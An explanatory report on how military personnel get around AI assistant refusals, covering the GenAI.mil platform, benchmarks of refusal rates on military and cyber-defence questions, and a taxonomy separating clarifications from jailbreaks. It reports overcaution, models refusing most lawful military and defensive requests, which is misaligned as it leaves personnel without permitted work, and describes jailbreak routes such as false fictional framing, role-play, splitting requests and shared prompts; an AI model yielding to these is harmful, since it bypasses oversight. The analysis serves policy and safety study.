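# How military personnel get around AI refusals, and what this does to testing, logs and responsibility

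## How assistants refuse, and where the armed forces use them

A refusal is a reply in which an AI assistant declines a request for safety or policy reasons. Companies that build assistants for the public train them to decline, among other things, help with weapons and with breaking into computers. Some of what the assistants decline is lawful and ordinary work for a soldier, a military planner or a network defender. A person who is refused can drop the request, ask whoever has the authority for an exception, or use a workaround, which is a way of getting the refused result that the responsible authority has not approved for that purpose. Workarounds range from rewording a question to running a different model on a private laptop. They raise questions about testing, approval and records, because armed forces do all three on the assumption that people use the software they approved.

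There is little public evidence on how often military personnel work around AI refusals. There is far more on which assistants they have and how they use them, especially in the United States, where the Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) has made commercial assistants available to about three million people.

### Models, weights and system prompts

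A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation of it, a few characters at a time. An assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model's output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts in small steps during training until the output is close to what the developer wants. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. Google and OpenAI sell access to Gemini and ChatGPT as running services without publishing their weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anybody can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it.

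Most assistants also have a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the assistant places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. It might state who the users are, what tone to take and which subjects to avoid. Two services with identical model weights can answer the same question differently because their system prompts differ. Most news reports give only the model's name, which isn't enough to predict how a particular assistant will behave.

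### Three places where a request can stop

Trained behaviour is the hardest of the three to change. Developers train a model on examples of requests and preferred replies, some of which are refusals. The resulting tendency to decline is spread through the model's weights, not kept in a list that an administrator could edit, so changing it at its source means changing the weights. Only the company can do that for ChatGPT or Gemini, but anyone with the skill and hardware can do it for an open-weight model. Without retraining, a deployer who controls the system prompt still has some influence. Telling the model that its users are military logisticians may change what it declines, though how far it follows such an instruction also depends on its training. Training can also produce deflections, which are easier to miss than refusals because they neither decline nor answer, for example by staying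 general or changing the subject.

A runtime filter is separate software that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks whatever its rules prohibit. Its operator can tighten it, loosen it or switch it off without changing the model's weights. Depending on the contract, the operator may be the model's developer, a cloud company or the customer. Users often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the request or the model refused it, which makes it harder to know whom to ask for a change.

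The provider's terms of use are a contract and do not themselves block requests. A provider that finds a breach can warn the customer or suspend the account. It can also train its models or set its filters to match the terms. The provider and customer can renegotiate the terms without changing any software.

Reports on military AI tend to confuse what a contract permits with what a model will do. A contract that permits every lawful use does not change the model's weights, so a model trained with safeguards may still refuse lawful requests. TechRadar, covering OpenAI's agreement to supply the US military with ChatGPT, reported that safeguards sit at the level of the model and that the military may put the assistant to "all lawful uses". It concluded that the assistant should not be technically restricted, which does not follow from the contract's terms. Particle News, an aggregator relaying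 Reuters, reported that OpenAI had relaxed many of its standard user limits for the department, which could mean a contract clause, a filter setting or a change in training. A user can therefore have full permission under the contract and still be refused, which presumably creates much of the pressure towards workarounds.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Department of War's platform for unclassified work with commercial AI. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. In the launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025), officials promised that other companies' models would follow. The same day, Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the whole workforce a memo telling them to log in, learn the platform and bring it into their daily work immediately, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military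 AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025).

Guidance on GenAI.mil lagged behind the instruction to use it. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports that, about a week after the launch, current and former personnel said they had received no formal training and no comprehensive guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. Some had previously used public chatbots for the same paperwork. Those interviewed complained about accuracy, privacy, generic prose and missing features that older military tools had offered, but not about refusals. This is weak evidence, because the group was small, mostly anonymous and interviewed in the platform's first days, but it suggests that refusals were not new users' main concern.

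Gemini was the only model on the platform for nearly nine months. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's assistant, and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Anthropic's Claude is not on the platform because of a contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. All three models on the platform are accredited at Impact Level 5, the department's highest cloud-security level for sensitive unclassified data. Users can therefore enter controlled unclassified information, which *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) describes as sensitive, unclassified government information that needs specific safeguards.

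Engineers built ChatGPT Mil to be separate from the commercial ChatGPT because controlled information cannot go into a commercial model, according to a defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The official described this as a security measure and did not say whether the military version refuses different requests. Anyone who tests the public ChatGPT and applies the result to ChatGPT Mil is therefore assuming that the two refuse the same things. The official also said that the department wants several models on the platform so that people can choose the one they prefer for a task. A user who gets a refusal from Gemini and puts the same permitted request to ChatGPT Mil is therefore not using a workaround, since the department has approved both for that kind of work.

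The number of people who use GenAI.mil depends on what one counts. In February, officials claimed in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that the platform had more than a million unique users after two months. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* put the figure at over 1.7 million by late August. On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, also gave 1.7 million, out of a workforce of 3 million, and said about half a million use generative AI pretty much every day, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed the headline figure to a top department official. That figure conflicts with Mazol's, because a single week's users cannot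 outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Cameron Stanley, who heads the department's AI office, was already giving 1.7 million around the start of July, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*. Or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people.

The totals also overstate how much people depend on the platform. In June Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Department of War counted over 1.6 million users and tens of millions of prompts in the first six months. That is between a dozen and sixty prompts per person, so many people appear to have tried the platform and far fewer appear to rely on it. Mazol's figure of half a million near-daily users is probably the better guide to how many people meet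 refusals often enough to learn ways around them.

### Staff work and what it feeds

OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov in background talks before the August launch that the models on GenAI.mil are not intended for combat. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to suit combat. The first claim is a statement of intent, mostly from unnamed people, but the department's general position is that it should be able to use AI products as it likes.

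Other systems serve operations. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Michael divides the department's AI effort into enterprise work, intelligence and warfighting, and calls warfighting the main focus. The leading operational platform is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for command and control and for combining intelligence. It belongs to the department's AI office, recently renamed from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super Intelligence Office after the president ordered agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". For *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) asked Pentagon spokespersons in November who directs the Maven programme, but they would not confirm it.

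Mazol said in September that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which are more tightly restricted. Edwards, relaying Defense One, had written in July that companies including OpenAI and Google already operated on GenAI.mil at Impact Levels 6 and 7, above the level for unclassified data. That is hard to reconcile with Stanley's remark in the same article that the department was still looking at higher classification levels for the platform, or with Mazol's description of the move as a future step. According to Particle News, OpenAI would also need a new or modified agreement for classified work, so a change of network can also change the terms of use.

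Most documented use is staff work. The people who spoke to DefenseScoop in the first weeks were writing emails, memos, award packages, performance reviews, orders and training plans. An infantry corporal had drafted standard operating procedures for his company. The department describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that logisticians might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or to draft transport requirements.

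Little of this looks like something a public assistant would refuse, though how often one does would have to be measured. But staff paperwork can lead to action, as when somebody carries out a written order. Personnel asked DefenseScoop whether anyone should use the platform for a rifle range's risk worksheet or a drone flight's weather analysis, and who would be to blame if an error in one of them caused an injury. Task forces now also build tools inside units. One team working with the 101st Airborne Division made an agent, a model set up to carry out a sequence of steps, that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, as its leader claimed in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. At the same event, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, described a hypothetical AI system that combines maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data, each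 properly protected, and produces an assessment, found in no single source document, of which units are about to be vulnerable. A refusal or deflection in the middle of such a chain could leave a gap that the commander who receives the result never sees, and an answer that a user obtained by a workaround could reach the same commander without anyone marking it as such.

### Approval, logs and baselines

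Approval of a tool for a network means that an authorized official has reviewed the security evidence and accepted the risk of running the tool there with specified kinds of data. In the US, this decision is called an authority to operate. For a large model on GenAI.mil, a former official told Nextgov, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. For commercial software generally, MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports that an Army system called Project Gatekeeper now scans code in isolation and generates the paperwork officials use to make the decision, a review that previously took some vendors six to eight months or longer. Approval for one network does not extend to others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon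 Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that in 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT, the Air Force's own assistant, from Army networks while the Air Force was offering it to its own people. The programme had 700,000 users when it closed that December to make way for GenAI.mil. Similarly, permission to use ChatGPT Mil does not allow anyone to paste official material into the public ChatGPT. Because the decision rests largely on security, a fully approved tool can still refuse work that people need it to do.

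A log is a record of who asked what, when, which model version they used, and what it returned. A baseline is the approved and recorded description of a system at a given time, which the organisation uses to judge later changes.

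## How often assistants refuse legitimate military requests

Users have a reason to look for a workaround only when an assistant refuses something they need. In 2026, two research groups published tests of how often AI models refuse military questions. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, refused 94.7% of the questions in one test and none in the other. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers chose their questions, and neither figure estimates how often assistants obstruct military work.

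### When a refusal is a mistake

A refusal is a mistake only if it blocks a needed task, meaning one that is lawful, is part of the user's duties and complies with the rules of the system the user is working on.

An assistant is right to decline to draft an order to fire on shipwrecked survivors, because the order would be unlawful. Futurism's *Strike One* describes a Reddit screenshot in which GenAI.mil called a hypothetical order of this kind "unambiguously illegal". The chatbot was answering a legal question, not refusing a request. A screenshot is weak evidence, though a military source told another outlet that the chatbot had given a similar answer. The exchange at least suggests that the chatbot will discuss killing when the question is about the law.

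A refusal can also be correct when the work is lawful. The Marine Corps bars protected health information and classified data from GenAI.mil (Smith, 2026, *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*). A clerk who asks the assistant there to summarise marines' medical records may have a good purpose and the right job, but the records aren't allowed on that system. The same request would be a needed task on a system approved for health records.

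The user's duties are the hardest of these conditions for an assistant to check. A combat engineer may need to know how much explosive will bring down a bridge and a payroll clerk doesn't, but either can ask the same question. A list of refused questions therefore can't show by itself how many refusals were mistakes, because that depends on who would ask the questions and where.

### EdgeRunner's 221 questions

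EdgeRunner AI builds language models for military users, mainly to run on local machines without a network connection. In March 2026, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at the company published *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, which presents what they believe is the first test of whether models refuse military questions. The main set, which they consider the most trustworthy, has 221 questions written by US Army veterans without AI help. The main author of the questions had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans looked for questions that were realistic, common and likely to draw a refusal from current models.

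The researchers asked 31 public models and three military ones the questions and sorted the replies into five groups: refusals, deflections, replies in which the model declined because it lacked the information, blank replies and answers. They attributed the blank replies to runtime filters.

A program first searched each reply for about sixty words and phrases that tend to appear in refusals, from "I can't" to ordinary words such as "safe" and "legal". If it found one, a second language model, the judge, chose the category. Replies with none of the listed words counted as answers. The researchers had also tried using the judge alone, but it marked many full answers as refusals or deflections, typically because the content triggered its own safety training and it misread the task. The word search prevents many of these errors but misses evasive replies that contain none of the listed words,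 so the true deflection rates may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

FitzGerald and colleagues settled on this procedure after tens of rounds of adjustment and human checking. They also compared three language models as judges, and pairs of judges agreed on between 98.6% and 99.4% of the replies. The choice of judge therefore makes little difference, but all three could share the same mistakes, and the researchers have not yet tested the judge against replies labelled by people.

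Results for some of the models, as percentages of the veterans' questions, were:

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Lacked information | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 0.6 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
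| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 97.3 |

DeepSeek R1 had the highest answer rate of the 31 public models and GPT 5 Nano the lowest. Only three models answered more than half the questions, and the median answer rate was 28.5%. With so few questions, a result near 50% has a margin of error of six or seven points, so only large differences between models mean much.

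The three model families now on GenAI.mil behaved differently. Google's Gemini models answered between 38% and 42% of the questions, while none of OpenAI's answered more than 12.5%. Grok 4.1 Fast's results depended heavily on whether it wrote out intermediate reasoning before replying. The Grok on GenAI.mil also has several reasoning modes, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (2026), so two people using the same approved product might get different numbers of refusals. This is a guess, because the researchers tested the public versions and not the military ones.

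EdgeRunner made its own military model, EdgeRunner 20B, by training gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. The model did about as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on tests of military knowledge. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model did better than GPT-5 in three of twelve comparisons and worse in two, with no statistically significant difference in the rest. Yet it refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, almost exactly as many as gpt-oss-20b did. A buyer who checks only what a military model knows could therefore miss that it refuses nearly all questions like these.

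A different EdgeRunner model, built on Mistral Small 3.2, refused 33.8% of requests. The choice of starting model therefore seems to matter a great deal, but without a refusal rate for the original Mistral model, it is hard to separate the starting model's effect from that of EdgeRunner's training.

### What happened when models wrote the questions

The company also used language models to produce two larger sets of questions. For one set, three models wrote variations on the veterans' questions, and the researchers kept the 1,500 that scored best for realism, quality and similar criteria. All 31 public models answered a larger share of the variations than of the originals. Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, went from 17.5% to 69.3%, and GPT 5.2 from 4.2% to 15.9%. Perhaps the models that wrote the variations toned the questions down. Although the rates changed a lot, the models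 that refused most on one set also tended to refuse most on the other, with a correlation above 0.9. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them refuses.

For the other set, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b write 1,047 questions from scratch across 62 categories, from nuclear strategy to personnel management. They describe these as legitimate queries that a model might treat as unsafe, but their prompt asked for requests that an assistant "should" refuse, for instance because they seek classified details. They then filtered out requests for illegal activities, and acknowledge that many of the remaining questions are unrealistic or impossible to answer. GPT 5.2 refused 89.7% of this set. Some of those refusals were surely correct, because military work doesn't require asking for classified details on an unclassified system.

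### ARMOR 2025

The test on which GPT-5 Mini refused nothing is *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which comes from Virginia Tech and was partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research. It was designed to test whether models follow the rules that bind US forces. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote its 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, from passages in the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. People checked the questions against the sources. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits the attack. The correct option is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the unit must take feasible precautions.

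Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, refused none of the 519 questions. Six refused a few, from 0.4% for Llama 4 17B to 1.7% for Qwen 3 Next 80B. These rates may be slightly too high, because any reply that didn't match one of the three options counted as a refusal. The paper also has some counting errors, though they wouldn't move the rates far from zero. Its text gives 21 models but its results list 20, and it reports that DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories although the model refused only seven questions.

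Johns and colleagues argue that rare refusals still matter because they cluster around serious questions, such as when troops may open fire or how to handle detainees. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of them. That may be so, but all the models together refused only 33 times, which is very little evidence for a pattern.

### Why the results differ so much

EdgeRunner's veterans looked for questions that models were likely to refuse, while the Virginia Tech researchers reviewed theirs by hand to avoid violence, so that oversensitive safety training would not distort the results. They still included the civilian-casualties question, but it is about the legal limit on an attack rather than how to carry one out.

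The format also matters, because a model taking a multiple-choice test only has to pick a letter, and all the text that might worry its developer is already in the question, while a free answer requires it to write the dangerous detail itself. Multiple choice also gives the model little chance to deflect, which MiniMax M2 did in more than a fifth of its replies to the veterans.

Neither group tested the same questions in different formats, so it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from the format and how much from the questions. EdgeRunner's earlier tests of military knowledge required free-form answers on infantry work, combat medicine and cyber operations. The company later altered EdgeRunner 20B so that it answered far more of the veterans' questions, but its average score on the knowledge tests did not rise. If refusals had been lowering that score much, it probably would have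 risen, though the alteration could also have done damage that hid the gain. This suggests that asking for free-form answers on military subjects doesn't cause mass refusals by itself, and that the veterans' choice of questions accounts for much of the difference.

The models also rank differently in the two tests. DeepSeek R1 refused less than any other public model in EdgeRunner's test but had the second-highest refusal rate in ARMOR 2025. A buyer would do better to test models on the unit's own work than to rely on either ranking.

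### From refused questions to obstructed work

How often a person meets refusals depends on what that person asks. Let *s* be the share of someone's requests that resemble the veterans' questions, *p* the refusal rate on those requests and *q* the refusal rate on everything else. The overall rate is then

*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

EdgeRunner measured *p*, the share of requests of this kind that a model refuses, at about 95% for GPT 5.2. If one in a hundred of a user's requests is of this kind and the model never refuses the others, it refuses about 1% of all the user's requests. If three in ten are of this kind, it refuses nearly 29%. A Special Forces sergeant who studies terrorist tactics might see a rate near 29%, and someone who writes award citations all day would see almost no refusals.

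The veterans were supposed to choose common questions, which would make *s* fairly large for someone. But they used their own judgement of what was common, and outsiders can't check it because EdgeRunner has not published the 221 questions, only the set that gpt-oss-120b wrote from scratch. EdgeRunner also concludes in its paper that armed forces need models built for them from the ground up, which it sells. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong.

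Most documented use of GenAI.mil is routine staff work, so *s* is probably small for most of its users. But if each of the half a million near-daily users made one request a day and assistants refused only one in a hundred, there would still be 5,000 refusals a day.

Non-exhaustive searches found no refusal rate for GenAI.mil, no first-hand accounts of refusals by service members and no results on models released in 2026. The complaints that DefenseScoop collected in the platform's first days were about other things, with one possible exception. Even Tyler Saltsman, who founded EdgeRunner and later co-wrote its refusal paper, told the outlet that the main worry he heard was uncertainty about what was inside the model. The possible exception came from a reservist who had used Gemini to help write 60-day training plans and found them serviceable, but partly generic and without doctrinal terms.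 A generic reply can be a deflection, but a user cannot easily tell deflection from poor writing.

The best evidence on requests not chosen to provoke refusals comes from cyber defence. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Defending those systems was the students' authorised task, so a refusal was nearly always a mistake. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures count deflections and vague advice as refusals, so they are not directly comparable with EdgeRunner's refusal rates.

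The models refused none of the students' requests for help with reading logs, but they refused 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening systems, which means closing weaknesses that attackers could use. The students were not military personnel and newer models may behave differently, but military network defenders do much the same work. If refusals are pushing anyone in the armed forces towards workarounds, it is more likely to be these defenders than the far larger number of people who use GenAI.mil for paperwork.

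## Rewording, role-play and the line between a workaround and a clarification

Rewording the request is the quickest response to a refusal and needs nobody's permission, so it is probably also the most common, although no public figures show how often military personnel do it. The new wording sometimes supplies a fact that the assistant lacked and sometimes is a lie. A rule against workarounds has to distinguish between the two, even though either may be a single sentence.

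In an invented case, a planner choosing a road for a patrol asks an approved assistant what signs of a buried bomb to look for along a road, so that the patrol can avoid it. The assistant refuses, which is a mistake, because her question is lawful, part of her job and allowed by the platform's rules. The mistake is understandable, since someone who plants bombs could ask the same question to learn what to hide.

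### What counts as a workaround

A response to a refusal is a workaround if it meets three conditions:

- the assistant has refused, or the user expects it to;
- the user still wants the result;
- the responsible authority has not approved the route for that purpose.

Expected refusals count because experienced users learn to work around them in advance. A planner who has received the same refusal twice may open her next chat with a cover story, and that chat will contain no refusal.

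Approval is the hardest condition to apply because rules on AI use seldom address rewording. A workable reading is that approval of an assistant covers ordinary use, which includes asking honest questions, adding true details and trying again, as long as the user follows the rules on data. It does not cover entering false information to get past a refusal.

On this reading, a user clarifies a request by adding something true and relevant, or by rewording the question honestly, and putting it to the same approved assistant. This is not a workaround. A jailbreak is a workaround that uses misleading or manipulative input to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. Many workarounds are not jailbreaks. For example, if the planner copies her question into an unapproved tool that answers it straight away, she has worked around the refusal without deceiving anyone.

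An authorised exception is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to let an assistant answer a kind of request it would otherwise refuse. Security testers with written permission to try misleading prompts are therefore not jailbreaking the model, even though they type the same words as an unauthorised user would. These terms describe how far an organisation controls what its people do with a model, not what happens inside the model.

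Researchers who study offices and hospitals generally use "workaround" more loosely. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014), based on a review of more than 300 articles, defines a workaround as any goal-driven change to an existing way of working that people make to get past something they see as an obstacle. It lists four preconditions: an existing process or policy, a goal, a perceived obstacle, and the ability to imagine and carry out a way past it. None of these requires breaking a rule. IT service desks, for example, devise workarounds as part of their official duties and record them for others to use.

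By Alter's definition, the planner would be using a workaround even if she only explained truthfully why she was asking. The definition suits his aim of explaining how people cope with obstacles of every kind, but it is too broad for an armed force that wants to know whether its people are using an assistant in ways it has approved. Azad and King, whose definition Alter quotes, limit computer workarounds to non-compliant behaviour, which is closer to what the force needs. However, under this narrower definition, something can count as acceptable merely because nobody has made a rule about it.

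The disagreement also affects what anyone can conclude from counts of workarounds. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) points out that researchers have defined the term so differently that they have not always studied the same thing. A survey that asked soldiers whether they had ever "worked around" a refusal would have the same problem, since some soldiers would count an honest second attempt and others wouldn't.

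### The planner's options

Suppose the planner replies that she is choosing a route and wants to keep a patrol away from bombs. This is true and relevant, so it is a clarification. Rewording is also a clarification if she replaces slang with the term from an Army manual. But it is a jailbreak if she picks vague words so that the model won't connect the question with bombs, because she is then misleading it.

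The assistant cannot check her explanation, and a bomber could type the same words. Whether the explanation is a clarification therefore depends on facts outside the chat, such as who she is and what she is working on. Even true context is not always allowed. If the patrol's route is classified and she types it into an unclassified platform, she has used a method nobody approved to get a refused result. That is a workaround even though she deceived no one, and it could do more harm than a lie that reveals nothing.

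If she falsely claims that the question is for a novel, she is jailbreaking the model. Her good motive doesn't change this, though it may well affect how her commander treats her. People in other jobs do much the same. Alter cites a study of a call centre whose staff spoke of "lying to the computer" when they entered false information to get past blocks in the software. They did it to serve customers, which they regarded as their real job.

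Role-play is harder to classify than a plain lie. Asking an assistant to reply as an experienced combat engineer makes no false claim, and people often do it to get the right level of detail. It becomes a jailbreak when the user sets up the role to make the model drop a refusal. The wording could be identical in both cases, so someone reading the chat later may be unable to tell which it was. Military staff also write fictional scenarios for training. A planner who truthfully says her question is for an exercise is giving a clarification, even though the scenario is made up.

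She could also split the request into harmless-looking parts and put the answers together herself. Everything she types may be true. Alter describes an accountant who advises a client to split one large contract into two to gain a tax deduction, and he regards this as competent work. He also cites a study of five nursing homes where software blocked excessive doses of medicine. Instead of discussing the dose with the pharmacist or physician, staff often entered several smaller doses that were each acceptable but added up to the full amount the software was meant to block.

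If the planner splits her question to hide what the parts add up to, her split is like the nursing homes' and counts as a jailbreak, because leaving out the purpose can mislead as effectively as inventing one. She is using the assistant normally if she splits the question only because long questions get muddled answers. Either way, the assistant never receives the whole problem, so it can't weigh one sign against another or warn her that she has forgotten something.

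Trying a second approved model on the same platform, such as ChatGPT Mil after Gemini on GenAI.mil, is usually not a workaround. It is one if the first model refused because the request contained data that the platform's rules exclude, since those rules cover the second model too. It is also one if the unit requires its people to take that kind of refusal to a supervisor first. Even where switching is allowed, a user who tries models until one answers ends up with the most permissive model's answer, and that model isn't necessarily the most accurate about buried bombs.

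The last option is a prompt that the unit passes around. Suppose an engineer wrote it, and it says truthfully that the user clears roads of bombs for a living. This is a clarification when the engineer uses it, but it is false when a payroll clerk pastes it in, and it is a jailbreak if the clerk uses it to get past a refusal. The clerk might not know this, since someone who has only ever used the unit's prompt may never have seen the refusal it was written to avoid.

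A prompt like this can look official when it isn't. In a hotel chain that Alter describes, a manager got around limits on the company's network by paying for a private connection, with the tacit support of his immediate boss and the hotel's general manager. Tacit support isn't a recorded decision, and a local boss may have no authority over the rule. A sergeant who shares a prompt approvingly is in a similar position to those bosses. If the official responsible for the platform reviewed the prompt, decided who could use it and recorded the decision, using it within those limits would be an authorised exception.

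Shared prompts also tend to last. Alter describes workarounds that start as improvisations lasting seconds or minutes and become routine within days or weeks. In one example, hospital interns handed down a list of workarounds to the next generation. People could likewise keep using a prompt after the refusal it was written for is gone, pasting it into models that nobody has tested with it.

### Why a refusal rate describes only first attempts

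FitzGerald and colleagues tested models with questions written by Army veterans. They scored the reply to each question and described no follow-up attempts. Some of their published rates are smaller than one question in 221, so they presumably ran the questions several times and averaged the results, but each run would still be a first attempt. A 95% refusal rate therefore means that a model refused 95 out of 100 questions on the first attempt. It doesn't measure how many users would end up without an answer.

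Suppose each rewording of a refused question has a 5% chance of getting an answer, and that the attempts are independent, so one failure says nothing about the next. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one, and the chance would pass 50% at 14 attempts. The 5% is an illustration, since neither EdgeRunner nor anyone else has published such a figure for military questions.

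Independence is also an assumption, and it is probably wrong. A model may refuse some questions however the user phrases them and readily answer others once they are reworded. If half of all refused questions have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds only about 33% of the time. In the extreme case, where one question in twenty gets an answer at the first rewording and the rest never do, ten attempts are no better than one. But people also learn from failure. If a user's chance per attempt doubles from 5% to 10% after five attempts, at least one of ten succeeds about 54% of the time.

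Retries also make the refusal rate in an organisation's records misleading. Suppose each rewording has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, and every user stops after getting one or after ten failures. About 95% of the recorded rewordings would be refused, yet 40% of the users would have got what they wanted. To find out how many people an assistant stops, an analyst would have to group the requests by task and look at how each task ended.

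The public models answered EdgeRunner's model-written variations at higher rates, which is weak evidence that wording matters. But the researchers had asked for variations that were similar but materially different, so the change in substance may explain some or all of the gap. A better test would change the wording without changing the meaning, and record how many attempts each question took.

Changing models has a similar effect to rewording. In the same test, Gemini 3 Flash answered 42.4% of the questions and Grok 4.1 Fast, with its reasoning off, answered 58.1%. At least one of the two would answer about 76% of the questions if their refusals were unrelated, but only 58% if Grok answered everything that Gemini did. The true figure for these public versions is probably between 58% and 76%, since questions that trouble one developer are likely to trouble another.

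### How good the answers are

An answer obtained through a jailbreak may be less accurate than one the model would have given freely. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing with some jailbreaks to 92% with others. Newer models seem to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to reason as long as it could. Accuracy fell more on tasks that needed reasoning than on tasks that needed only recall.

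These averages may be too favourable for an ordinary user. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and counted only the best score. They tested only Claude models, which are not on GenAI.mil, and all their questions were multiple-choice questions on biology and related science. Both groups also had answer keys, so they could see when a model was wrong. The planner has no answer key, and she is asking the model because she doesn't already know which signs matter.

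Neither result applies to clarifications. True context may well improve an answer, because the assistant can fit its reply to a patrol that has to choose a road. A false story about a novel could make the answer worse by prompting details that suit a scene but don't help anyone find a bomb. Nobody has measured either effect on questions like the planner's, but these possible effects are a practical reason to prefer honest context, even for someone who doesn't care about the rules.

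### What hospital barcode checks suggest

The best evidence on how skilled people treat a safety control that gets in their way comes from outside the military, because there is no comparable study of soldiers and AI refusals. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied barcode checks at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on its package and the patient's wristband, and software compares both with the patient's orders. If something doesn't match, an alert appears, and the nurse can fix the problem or override the alert and state a reason.

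The researchers watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and took part in one hospital's analysis of how its process could fail. They also reviewed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They checked each practice against hospital policy before calling it a workaround, which is similar to the test in the definition above of whether anyone approved the route.

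They found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they did steps out of order, typically recording a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they took unauthorised steps. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their belt rings, and scanned those instead of going to the bedside.

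Koppel and colleagues traced these practices to 31 probable causes, including torn labels, flat batteries, carts too big for the patient's room, sleeping patients and emergencies. Problems with the technology and with how the hospital organised its work each contributed to all 15 kinds of workaround. None was malicious, and some were deliberate trade-offs, as when a nurse gave an urgent drug without stopping to scan it. The planner might reason the same way if a patrol were about to leave.

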